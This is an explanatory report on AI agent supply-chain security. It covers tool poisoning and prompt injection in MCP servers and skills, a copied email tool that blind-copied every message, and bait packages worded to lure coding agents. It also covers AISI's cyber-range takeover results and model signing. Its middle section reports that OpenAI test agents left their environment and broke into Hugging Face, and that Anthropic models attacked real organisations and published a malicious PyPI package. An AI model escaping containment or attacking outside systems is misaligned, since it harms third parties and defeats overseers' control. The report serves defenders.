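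### How a tool or skill reaches the model

*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes how agents usually connect to third-party tools. A user finds a server in a *registry*, an online catalogue, and adds it to the *host*, the program that runs the agent. The host gives the model a description of each of the server's tools. When the model outputs a request to use one, the host turns the request into a call to the server and passes the result back to the model. The study found that hosts had no way to verify the model's output before acting on it.

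A server's author can put text in front of the model in two places: the tool's description and its results. A skill consists largely of text written for the model to read.

Suppose the company with the contracts assistant adds a currency converter. The converter's description contains an instruction to include the full contract with every request, supposedly for accuracy. If the model follows it, the assistant sends contracts to the server of the converter's developer, who couldn't otherwise open them, even though the company has installed no malicious code. Putting harmful instructions in a tool's description is called *tool poisoning*. The security company Island points out that such text does nothing by itself. In the case it describes, the host had to offer the tool, and the model had to call it and follow the instruction.

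The harm an agent can cause depends on what it is allowed to do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says that the potential damage grows directly with the trust and permissions a user has granted.

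Skills are harder to monitor than MCP servers, according to a white paper by the vendor Noma Security, summarised in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). When an agent calls an MCP tool, the company using the agent can log what the agent sent and what the tool returned. It can also see when the agent loads a skill. But if the agent later deletes a file, nobody can say with confidence which sentence of the skill led to the deletion, because the skill's effect also depends on the rest of the conversation.

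### Ox Security's study

Ox Security, which sells security products, examined 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code when installed or imported. Among the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code when installed or imported, and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out.

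These percentages describe only flagged components, so they don't show how common harmful tools are. If Ox had flagged 1,000 servers out of 100,000, for example, 22% would be 220 servers, or 0.22% of the total.

Snyk, also a vendor, scanned just under 4,000 skills. It found at least one critical problem in 534 of them (13.4%) and some flaw in 1,467 (36.8%). The critical problems include malware and prompt injection, but also passwords or keys that an author carelessly left in the file, so the share of deliberately malicious skills is probably lower than 13.4%.

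Since every skill gives instructions, a scanner also has to decide which ones are improper. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose as prompt injection. Under this definition, an instruction to upload files would suit a backup skill but not a spelling checker. Some of the skills behind Ox's 44% may have had a legitimate reason to send data, since at least 18% of flagged skills did so without counting as prompt injection. The scanner in *Exploring the Emerging Threats* combines fixed rules with language-model judges, and a skill's author might be able to mislead those judges too.

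### An email tool that copied every message

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server in real use. Postmark, an email service, publishes an MCP server on GitHub that lets AI assistants send mail. Another developer copied its code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Koi says 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address.

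The attack didn't need to deceive the model. The model called the tool to send an email, and the tool sent it and reported success. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed still contained the extra line.

Koi guessed that about 300 organisations used the package and together sent 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through it, based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643, so a typical week almost certainly had fewer than 1,500. As with LiteLLM, downloads are also a poor measure of the number of victims.

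### PromptMink

The PromptMink campaign used ordinary npm packages, but their documentation may have made coding agents more likely to install them. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes how the attackers published harmless-looking "bait" packages for cryptocurrency software, each of which listed many popular dependencies and a few malicious ones. The malicious dependencies searched the victim's computer for files containing passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers. Later versions also stole whole projects and gave the attackers remote access.

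The campaign was hard to stop because the bait and the malicious code were in separate packages. When npm removed one malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published identical code under a new name the same day and connected the bait package to it. The bait package kept whatever reputation it had built up. Over seven months, ReversingLabs, where Pezo works, found 60 packages with more than 300 versions. It attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

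The documentation contained boasts about how well each package did its job. Pezo suspects that the attackers wrote it for coding agents, which look for packages that fit their task. Attackers can test a description on the same model their victims use and reword it until the model recommends the package, which they can't do in the same way with a human target.

ReversingLabs found two projects in which an AI agent seems to have been fooled by a bait package. In January 2026, an agent named Zora wrote on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, that one of the bait packages had a function it needed. In February, a code change co-authored by Claude Opus added the same package to a cryptocurrency trading project. Neither case proves that the wording led an agent to choose the package, and the co-author label doesn't show whether the model or a person chose it. Pezo also claims that the campaign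 was better at fooling agents than people, but two cases are too few to support this.

### Why older checks fail

Before installing software, a company normally asks who published it, what code it runs and whether anyone has altered it. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't make clear whether these figures cover all MCP servers or only flagged ones.

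If a server runs on the publisher's machines, the company receives only the program's replies, so it has no file to scan or hash. The publisher may post source code, but the company can't confirm that the server runs that code. The publisher can replace the program without changing its name or address, and could even make it behave well for security testers and badly for everyone else.

Comparing a component's versions works well if an earlier one was clean. Koi's software flagged postmark-mcp because its behaviour had changed, and anyone who compared version 1.0.16 with the one before it would have seen the extra line. But Ox reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, which must mean 82% of the components it had judged malicious. For those, a reviewer has no clean version to compare against or pin.

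Reviewers can also miss an attack if they check each component separately. For example, one tool's description might include an instruction to save copies of documents in a certain folder, and another tool might later upload that folder as a "backup". In *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier research for overlooking attacks that involve several components.

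Skills have the advantage of usually being static files that someone has to update by hand, whereas a host set to use the latest version of an MCP server fetches any new release each time the agent loads. But Adversa AI describes how a skill's author can get around this by writing a skill that directs the agent to an external document, then editing that document after the skill has passed review. The edit doesn't change the skill's hash.

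Pinning also depends on the program that enforces it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in four popular coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini) that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one, even when the approved version was pinned by its hash. Users had to update the agent itself to fix the flaw.

### Controls and what they cost

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide from the NSA and five other agencies (NSA, 2026), recommends that companies keep a list of approved tools and versions and check it regularly. It also recommends tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If a company writes its own description for each tool, it removes any instructions the tool's author put in the original, but the tool's results can still contain instructions.

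With such a list, version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would have had to wait for a review. A similar list for packages could have stopped a coding agent from adding PromptMink's bait package on its own. The main drawback is the time reviews take. Noma says a typical large company connects well over 100 high-risk tools to its agents. If each of 100 tools had one update a month and each review took an hour, reviews would take 100 hours a month. Reviews also delay security fixes. Using fewer tools reduces both the review time and the delays.

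Narrow permissions limit the damage a harmful tool can do if it passes review. In another of the guide's examples, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything. The guide recommends least privilege, permission checks at every request, and temporary credentials for high-impact actions. It also suggests using separate agents for reading and for taking action.

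Such separation would address a common problem. Noma found that half of the MCP servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted text and have access to sensitive data, the combination Willison warns about. But the right permissions vary from one request to the next, as the GitLab example showed, so an agent with narrow permissions will sometimes fail at legitimate work. Narrow permissions also offer little protection when a tool misuses access it needs. For example, postmark-mcp misused only the ability to send email, which every email-sending tool must have.

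The guide calls for human approval of actions that have serious effects or are hard to reverse. Its examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls a day and each approval takes 30 seconds. Approving every call would take 100 minutes a day, but approving only the five most consequential would take two and a half minutes.

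However, approval does not cover what a tool does afterward. An employee who approves an email sees the recipient and text that the model proposed, but the malicious line in postmark-mcp added the hidden copy inside the tool, after any review.

Monitoring could have caught the extra copy, because the same unknown address would have appeared in the company's mail log with every message. The guide recommends logging how agents use tools and having software raise an alert, pause the agent or cut its permissions when the agent behaves unusually. A company can also store hashes of approved files and tool descriptions and raise an alert when one changes. If a server runs on the publisher's machines, this check detects changes to the tool descriptions but not to the code behind them. Alerts also take staff time, and the guide warns that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive.

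Even with these controls, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. This advice is reasonable for power grids and defence, two of the areas the guide is meant for, but it would rule out much of what other companies want from agents. A coding agent, for instance, usually needs access to private source code.

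For many companies, whether an agent's actions can be undone is probably a better guide than a blanket rule against sensitive work. A coding agent can work on an isolated copy of a project that contains no credentials, and a developer can check any new dependency before the code runs anywhere else. PromptMink could not have stolen passwords or wallet keys from such a copy, but it could still have taken the source code if the copy had an open internet connection. Checking each new package takes the developer some time. The contracts assistant would lose almost nothing by avoiding third-party tools, because the company could write the few simple tools it needs.

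## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face and what capable models change

People planned the attacks on LiteLLM and on users of the copied Postmark tool, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them. Tests that spring had already shown that the best models could take over a simulated company network.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures their hacking ability in two ways. Short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with a connection to the network and must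 complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do the same.

A long attack is much harder than any one of its steps. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step and no retries would finish all 32 steps only about 19% of the time, while one with a 99% chance would finish about 72% of the time. Real models can retry, but the calculation helps explain how a modest gain in skill can turn a model that never finishes into one that often does.

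According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 successes in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports 3 in 10. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

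AISI uses its short tasks to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the leading models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the faster trend predicted. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can't use them to measure how much better that model's successors are.

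### A better-defended network

The Last Ones is an easy target because it has no security staff, little defensive software, and a route its builders planted for the model to find. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results from Zero Energy, a harder range with no planted route. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company with separate parts for office work, administration and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. The model had to gain administrator control of the research part.

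| Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | none |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

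Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, though its true success rate could still be as low as about 78%.

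AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first, although they still had no login details. Zero Energy also lacks the cloud services that most companies rely on.

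Real networks are easier to attack in some ways, because they can have employees to deceive and forgotten old systems, which Zero Energy lacks. AISI also thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That seems reasonable, since many companies protect their networks less well than AISI protected this one.

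### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

In the July breach, agents had already faced a real company with working defences. OpenAI's agents left the environment where OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they got in through a malicious dataset that ran code in the software that processes uploaded datasets. From there they collected credentials for cloud services and for *clusters*, groups of computers that work together. Over a weekend they moved into several internal clusters.

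The agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, datasets and applications, and it checked its container images and software packages and found them clean. If the agents had replaced a popular model or package, the damage could have spread to every company that downloaded it. When Hugging Face published these findings on 16 July, it was still investigating whether the agents had reached any partner or customer data.

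Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real security alerts from noise. Several alerts, taken together, revealed the break-in. The company then closed both routes by which a dataset could run code, removed the intruders, and rebuilt the affected machines. It cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, asked users to replace their access tokens, and reported the break-in to the police.

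Another repair was to make sure serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend alerts took too long to reach someone who could act on them. Agents can attack on any day, but they can take advantage of slow responses on weekends.

Hugging Face had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruders had done. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

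Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. It advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need one.

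### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the breach the same week it detected it, but didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. It thought the intruder might have bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used one with public weights. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were involved.

Hugging Face then published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). In an update on 29 July, OpenAI said the security company CrowdStrike was helping it check what the models had done. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour. Outside review is valuable here because OpenAI holds much of the evidence about its own failure.

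On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some dating back to April. In one case, its model Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems. The malicious LiteLLM versions spread far more widely, with 119,000 downloads in March, but LiteLLM's attackers wanted to steal credentials, whereas Anthropic was only trying to run a test.

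### Less time to install fixes

A company can become less safe without changing anything it does if models help attackers exploit newly announced software flaws faster. In a hypothetical case, a company installs a fix five days after the flaw is announced. If attackers need three days to develop an attack, the company is exposed for two days. If a model shortens their work to five hours, the company is exposed for almost five days.

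Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, not days. OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) adds that the NCSC expects a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers flaws that have built up over years. Waiting three days before installing new versions would have protected LiteLLM's users, but a company that adopts this delay therefore has to exempt urgent fixes.

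Low cost may matter as much as speed. At $168 per run, $10,000 would pay for 59 attacks like the median one on Zero Energy. At that price, attackers might target small companies that were never worth weeks of a skilled attacker's time. But the price covers only the use of the model, and the attacker would still have to find a way in and avoid detection.

Attackers also need access to a capable model. Companies such as OpenAI can monitor their customers and block those who misuse a model, but nobody can do this once the weights are public. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about four months behind the leading closed models on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on the ranges. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Haigh expects public models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, but this date is uncertain because AISI cautions that it can't predict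 from its measurements whether public models will repeat the most recent jumps.

Most attacks still begin with familiar methods. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* summarises the NCSC's report on the year to August 2026, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, the misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public application or remote-access service. A company can therefore reduce its risk before the next flaw appears by taking systems off the public internet if they don't need to be there. Haigh also recommends tested backups, practice in responding to an attack, and *passkeys*, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device.

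### Isolation that holds against the model

Developers train models to stay within the limits of a task. This training is useful, but isolation shouldn't depend on it, just as a bank that trusts its staff still locks the vault. Isolation has to work even if the model tries to escape and is good at finding ways out.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI kept the internet switched off during all its Zero Energy tests. A model with no outside connection can't attack an outside company, however it behaves. But many agents need some connection to do their work, so the company running them has to specify exactly which addresses they can reach.

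People also make mistakes when they set up these barriers. AISI missed a configuration error despite five months of work with outside specialists, and Anthropic's incidents came from configuration errors too. A second barrier, preferably one that a different team sets up and checks, can compensate for a mistake in the first. An alarm outside the model's environment should stop the run if any unexpected traffic leaves the environment. The environment shouldn't contain real credentials, so that an agent that escapes has none to use.

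The breach shows why machines that process datasets need isolation too. Hugging Face's business requires it to accept datasets from strangers, and some of its software treated part of a dataset as code. A stranger's dataset, like an unverified pickle file, should be processed on an isolated machine.

### Narrow credentials and publishing rights

The credentials the agents collected helped them spread from one machine to several clusters. If the processing machine had held only a credential for reading one dataset and storing the result, the agents would have needed another flaw to go further.

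Short-lived credentials help less against fast agents than against people. Spread evenly over 48 hours, the 17,000 logged events would come to about 350 an hour. At that rate, an agent can still do a lot of damage with a stolen credential that expires after an hour. As in the TanStack attack, expiry gives little protection while the intruder is still on the machine, so limiting what each credential allows matters more.

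An agent's ability to publish software should be restricted separately because publishing affects people who have nothing to do with the agent's task. Anyone can create a PyPI account and upload a package, so withholding the company's publishing credential isn't enough. The network also has to block uploads to public registries and account creation there. If an agent's job includes preparing releases, it can hand the finished package to a person who checks it and publishes it from another machine. This takes a few minutes per release, much less time than cleaning up after a malicious one.

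### Telling the victims

A company whose agent breaks into another organisation usually has records that the victim lacks, such as which model was running, what commands it issued and which credentials it collected. Hugging Face had to reconstruct much of this from its own logs, and it publicly considered the wrong explanations for at least five days. A victim that gets these records early can start by replacing the credentials the agent collected, and can rule out that the attacker was a criminal who might sell the data.

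A security foundation for agents should therefore include a plan for warning outsiders. Someone has to keep the logs where the agent can't change them, know whom to call, and have the authority to call before the internal investigation is finished. Early warnings will sometimes be wrong or incomplete, and lawyers may advise waiting, but checking a mistaken warning takes the recipient some hours, while a late warning can give an intruder days to act. Anthropic's earliest tests were in April, so three months or more may have passed before the public disclosure.

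### Models that find and repair flaws

The abilities that help attackers also help defenders. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, reports that Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious flaws, including some in major operating systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the model-testing company Irregular, describes several *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's maker) that GPT-6 Astra discovered in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular is reporting these flaws to the makers and withholding the technical details until the flaws can be fixed.

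In a short exercise, AISI also had models search its own cloud systems for configuration errors, and it fixed weaknesses they found. The methods that took more human effort produced clearer and more useful results. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists further uses in detecting attacks and automating the response. The Hugging Face investigation is probably the best evidence so far that models can help defenders during a real incident, though it rests on the company's own account and its estimate of the time saved.

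Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. Suppose a software maker uses a leading model to find 1,000 flaws and can repair and test 20 a week. If attackers get a comparable public model four to seven months later, the maker will have repaired between about 340 and 600 of them by then. At 60 repairs a week, it would finish in about 17 weeks, around the earliest that attackers could have their model, but its customers would still have to install the updates.

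Defenders have advantages over attackers. A software maker can read its own source code, test a program before releasing it, and fix a flaw permanently, while an attacker has to find a flaw that is still there. But the attacker needs only one flaw and doesn't have to keep the program working for its users.

Nobody has yet measured whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. The ranges test attackers without a human defence team, and counts of discovered flaws don't show how many the makers repaired in time. *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint statement by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), predicts that AI will improve defence over time but warns that it is also making attacks faster and more sophisticated. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have similar tools, the advantage will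 move to areas where people still add something, such as recruiting an insider.

The answer probably differs between organisations. A company that installs updates within hours benefits each time a model finds a flaw and the maker fixes it. A power station whose control equipment can't be updated doesn't benefit, and attackers can search that equipment for flaws as easily as anyone else's. Haigh advises organisations to replace internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, or take them offline, and until then to assume that someone may already have broken in.

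## Model signing and the G7 parts list for AI

After the July breach, Hugging Face had to find out whether the intruders had altered any of the models it hosts. A *model signature* lets users check for themselves whether a downloaded model is the one its maker released. A company also needs a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI to look up which of its systems use a model that turns out to be harmful, since signatures don't record this. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of what an SBOM for AI should contain.

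### Signing a model, step by step

Hugging Face lets developers sign their uploads with GPG, an older signing program. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a paper from Google, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) reported that few developers did so. They suspected that slower uploads and the work of looking after a secret key discouraged them.

*Sigstore*, a free public service, takes over most of the work with keys. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer used it to build a signing tool for models, whose version 1.0 Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). In June 2025 OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, turned the tool's signature format into a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. It works like this:

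1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. A large model often consists of several weight files plus settings, and a changed setting can do as much harm as a changed weight.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into one list, the *manifest*. The manifest uses the format of *in-toto*, an open standard for signed statements about software.
3. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email account. Sigstore confirms the login and issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. The tool signs the manifest with this key, which expires soon afterwards.
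4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log called Rekor. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can quietly change or delete an entry.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. It also checks the signature, the log entry and the signer's identity, and stops if anything doesn't match.

Because the key expires, someone who steals it a week later can't sign anything with it. The log shows that the publisher signed while the key was still valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* adds that anyone can check a model's signature against the log. A publisher can also search the log for signatures that somebody else made in its name.

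According to the tool's own description, *model-signing 1.1.1*, signing a model produces a single file that contains the signed manifest and everything needed to verify it. The publisher can post this file next to the model.

The user has to know in advance whose signature to expect. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the verification command includes the expected identity and the login service that confirms it. Anyone with an account can sign, so the attackers who copied an OpenAI model in 2026 could have put a valid signature on their malicious repository under their own name. A user would have noticed the difference by comparing that signature with OpenAI's real identity, but not with an identity taken from the attackers' page.

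Chaudhuri and colleagues want model-sharing sites to check signatures and show the result on each model's page. They recommend that users also verify the signature themselves, in case someone breaks into the site. If the agents at Hugging Face had replaced a signed model, they could have changed the result shown on its page, but they couldn't have produced a new signature under the maker's identity without access to the maker's account.

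OpenSSF also lets publishers sign with ordinary key pairs or self-signed certificates instead of Sigstore's accounts and public log. The hashing method is the same. A company that signs models only for internal use may prefer this option, because an entry in a public log reveals that it signed something and when. But the company then has to protect its own keys.

If the team that trained a model signs it immediately, rather than waiting until upload, the signature also protects the model while it sits in the company's own storage. For long training runs on shared machines, Chaudhuri and colleagues advise signing every checkpoint. Otherwise an attacker could replace a checkpoint with an altered one, and training would continue from it after the next interruption.

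Their tool leaves this option off by default because it slows training. On a machine that hashes one gigabyte a second, a 16-gigabyte model takes 16 seconds, which hardly matters before a release. A one-terabyte checkpoint takes almost 17 minutes, and a long training run may save hundreds of them. Google was looking for ways to hash several parts at once.

### Recording how a model was made

The signature in these steps covers the finished files, and signed provenance also covers how they were made. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare training to a *build*, the step in which software developers turn source code into a finished program. Training takes datasets, training software and the code that defines the model as inputs, and produces a model. The researchers conclude that developers can protect training with the methods that already protect builds instead of inventing new ones.

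They consider these records especially important for models because nobody can read the weights. Suppose a developer discovers in June that an intruder had access to its training machines throughout March. With complete records, it can identify every model trained there that month and every later model derived from them, then examine or retrain those models. Without records, it has to suspect every model it has released since the start of March.

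Google had spent about ten years building such a system for its own software. It allowed a program to run on its main computers only if several people had approved the code and a protected build system had produced the program. In 2021 Google published a version for others to use, *SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), and later donated it to OpenSSF. Build Level 1 of SLSA requires only that a provenance record exist. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At Level 3, the service also isolates each build, so that the people and code involved in it can't forge its record. SLSA sets the rules for producing these records, which can be written in a format supplied by in-toto.

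Reaching the higher levels is difficult for models. A large training run can take weeks on special hardware that is hard to isolate. Engineers often carry out steps by hand that no central configuration records, and some training software lets them add data or code to a run that has already started. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to find out what really went in:

- The software that reads datasets can log each one. This misses any data that reaches the model by another path.
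- Engineers can search the storage system's logs, which cover every file access, but it is hard to match thousands of low-level entries to particular datasets.
- A sandbox can block every input that the engineers did not declare beforehand. This gives the most reliable record, but only if the organisation makes every team use it.

A developer can also choose how detailed the record is, noting only a dataset's name or storing a fingerprint of every document in it. The choice would matter after a poisoning attack like the one with 250 documents. If someone published the addresses of the poisoned pages, a developer with fingerprints could check within minutes whether its model had trained on them. A developer who had noted only the name of a web collection would have to find the original copy of that collection and search it. Fingerprinting billions of documents takes more storage and effort,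 and in 2024 Google had not decided which approach to use.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose members include Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Cisco, published *Signing ML Artifacts* in 2025. The paper describes how companies can introduce model signing gradually, in three levels. The first is a plain signature on the model. The second links that signature to those of the models and data the model was built from. The third adds structured statements that software can check against a company's rules.

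The middle level would help with adapters. An adapter's signature could include the hash of the base model it was trained on, so the company would notice if someone combined an approved adapter with a different base. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific software, proposed listing datasets in the same manifest as the model.

### A prototype that stops unverified models

*Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) describes a small working prototype of such a system that uses only existing open-source tools. Most of the paper is about a separate score for judging whether a model is ready for use.

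When fine-tuning ends, the prototype computes the checkpoint's hash and signs it through Sigstore under the identity of the automated pipeline. It also records the model's version, the name of its training dataset, the version of its safety rules and the time of training in a log that accepts only additions. Before the model runs, the server checks that the hash matches, that the signature is valid and appears in the log, and that the recorded details satisfy the company's policy, which might allow only certain datasets. If any check fails, the server doesn't load the model.

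Stopping the model is the most useful part of the design, since a warning would depend on someone reading it. Ahi and colleagues call the extra runtime work negligible, though they give no timings for the prototype. The claim is plausible because the server checks the model only when loading it, not for every question. The prototype shows that the parts work together, but not how often such a gate would block legitimate models in a company with hundreds of them. That rate would probably determine whether engineers keep the gate switched on.

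The policy check depends on the recorded details being correct. If the pipeline records the wrong dataset, the signature on that record is still valid. Ahi and colleagues concede that the prototype doesn't capture which data and training steps shaped the model's behaviour. They suggest logging the datasets' hashes before training starts, so that nobody can rewrite the record later. This would prove that a dataset existed before training, but not that the training run used it or that the run used no other data.

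### Who signs models today

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* states that the company signs every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, its site for distributing models and software. Signing is part of NVIDIA's publishing process, so its developers don't need to remember to do it. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that OMS is also built into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Models on Kaggle can therefore be signed, but not all of them necessarily are.

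NVIDIA and Google helped create the tool, so their use of it is weak evidence that others will adopt it. Hugging Face is a better test because it hosts millions of models from strangers, and the low use of GPG signatures there in 2024 was not encouraging. Sigstore should help because it removes the main inconvenience that Chaudhuri and colleagues blamed for that low use.

Signatures also protect only those who check them. Nguyen and colleagues searched for common ways of loading flagged models and found none that checked provenance. Even with NVIDIA's models, users have to install a separate tool to verify the signature and confirm independently that the model came from NVIDIA. The software that runs the models does automatically compare checksums, which are similar to hashes, and this catches damaged downloads. Most users will probably skip the signature check until their software does it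 for them.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular account or key signed exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the signer followed the training process described in the documentation, or that the model is harmless, since the signer may not know about a backdoor. A dishonest publisher can train a model on stolen data, name a different dataset in its description, and sign both the model and the description. An attacker who controls the publisher's pipeline can also obtain a genuine signature, as the worm in TanStack's packages did.

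Signed provenance makes it harder for a publisher to lie about how a model was trained if the training platform writes the record and the publisher can't change it. Outsiders still have to trust whoever runs the platform, because they can't confirm the record by repeating the training.

An old version of a model's signature stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in that version. An attacker who controls a download site could offer the old version as the latest one, and the hashes would match. To prevent this, the user's software has to check which version was signed as well as who signed it.

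A company that rents a model over the internet has no model file to check. It can only ask the provider to verify the model before running it, and to commit to doing so in the contract.

### The G7 list and its seven clusters

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* between August 2025 and February 2026. The agencies of all seven member countries, led by Germany and Italy, published it with the European Commission. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's announcement of 13 May, says the G7 document will probably change as AI develops.

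The document contains 50 elements, or kinds of information, in seven groups called clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: its author, date, version, signature and the tool that produced it |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's parts and producer, how data moves between the parts, and the intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, origins, training methods, limitations and licence |
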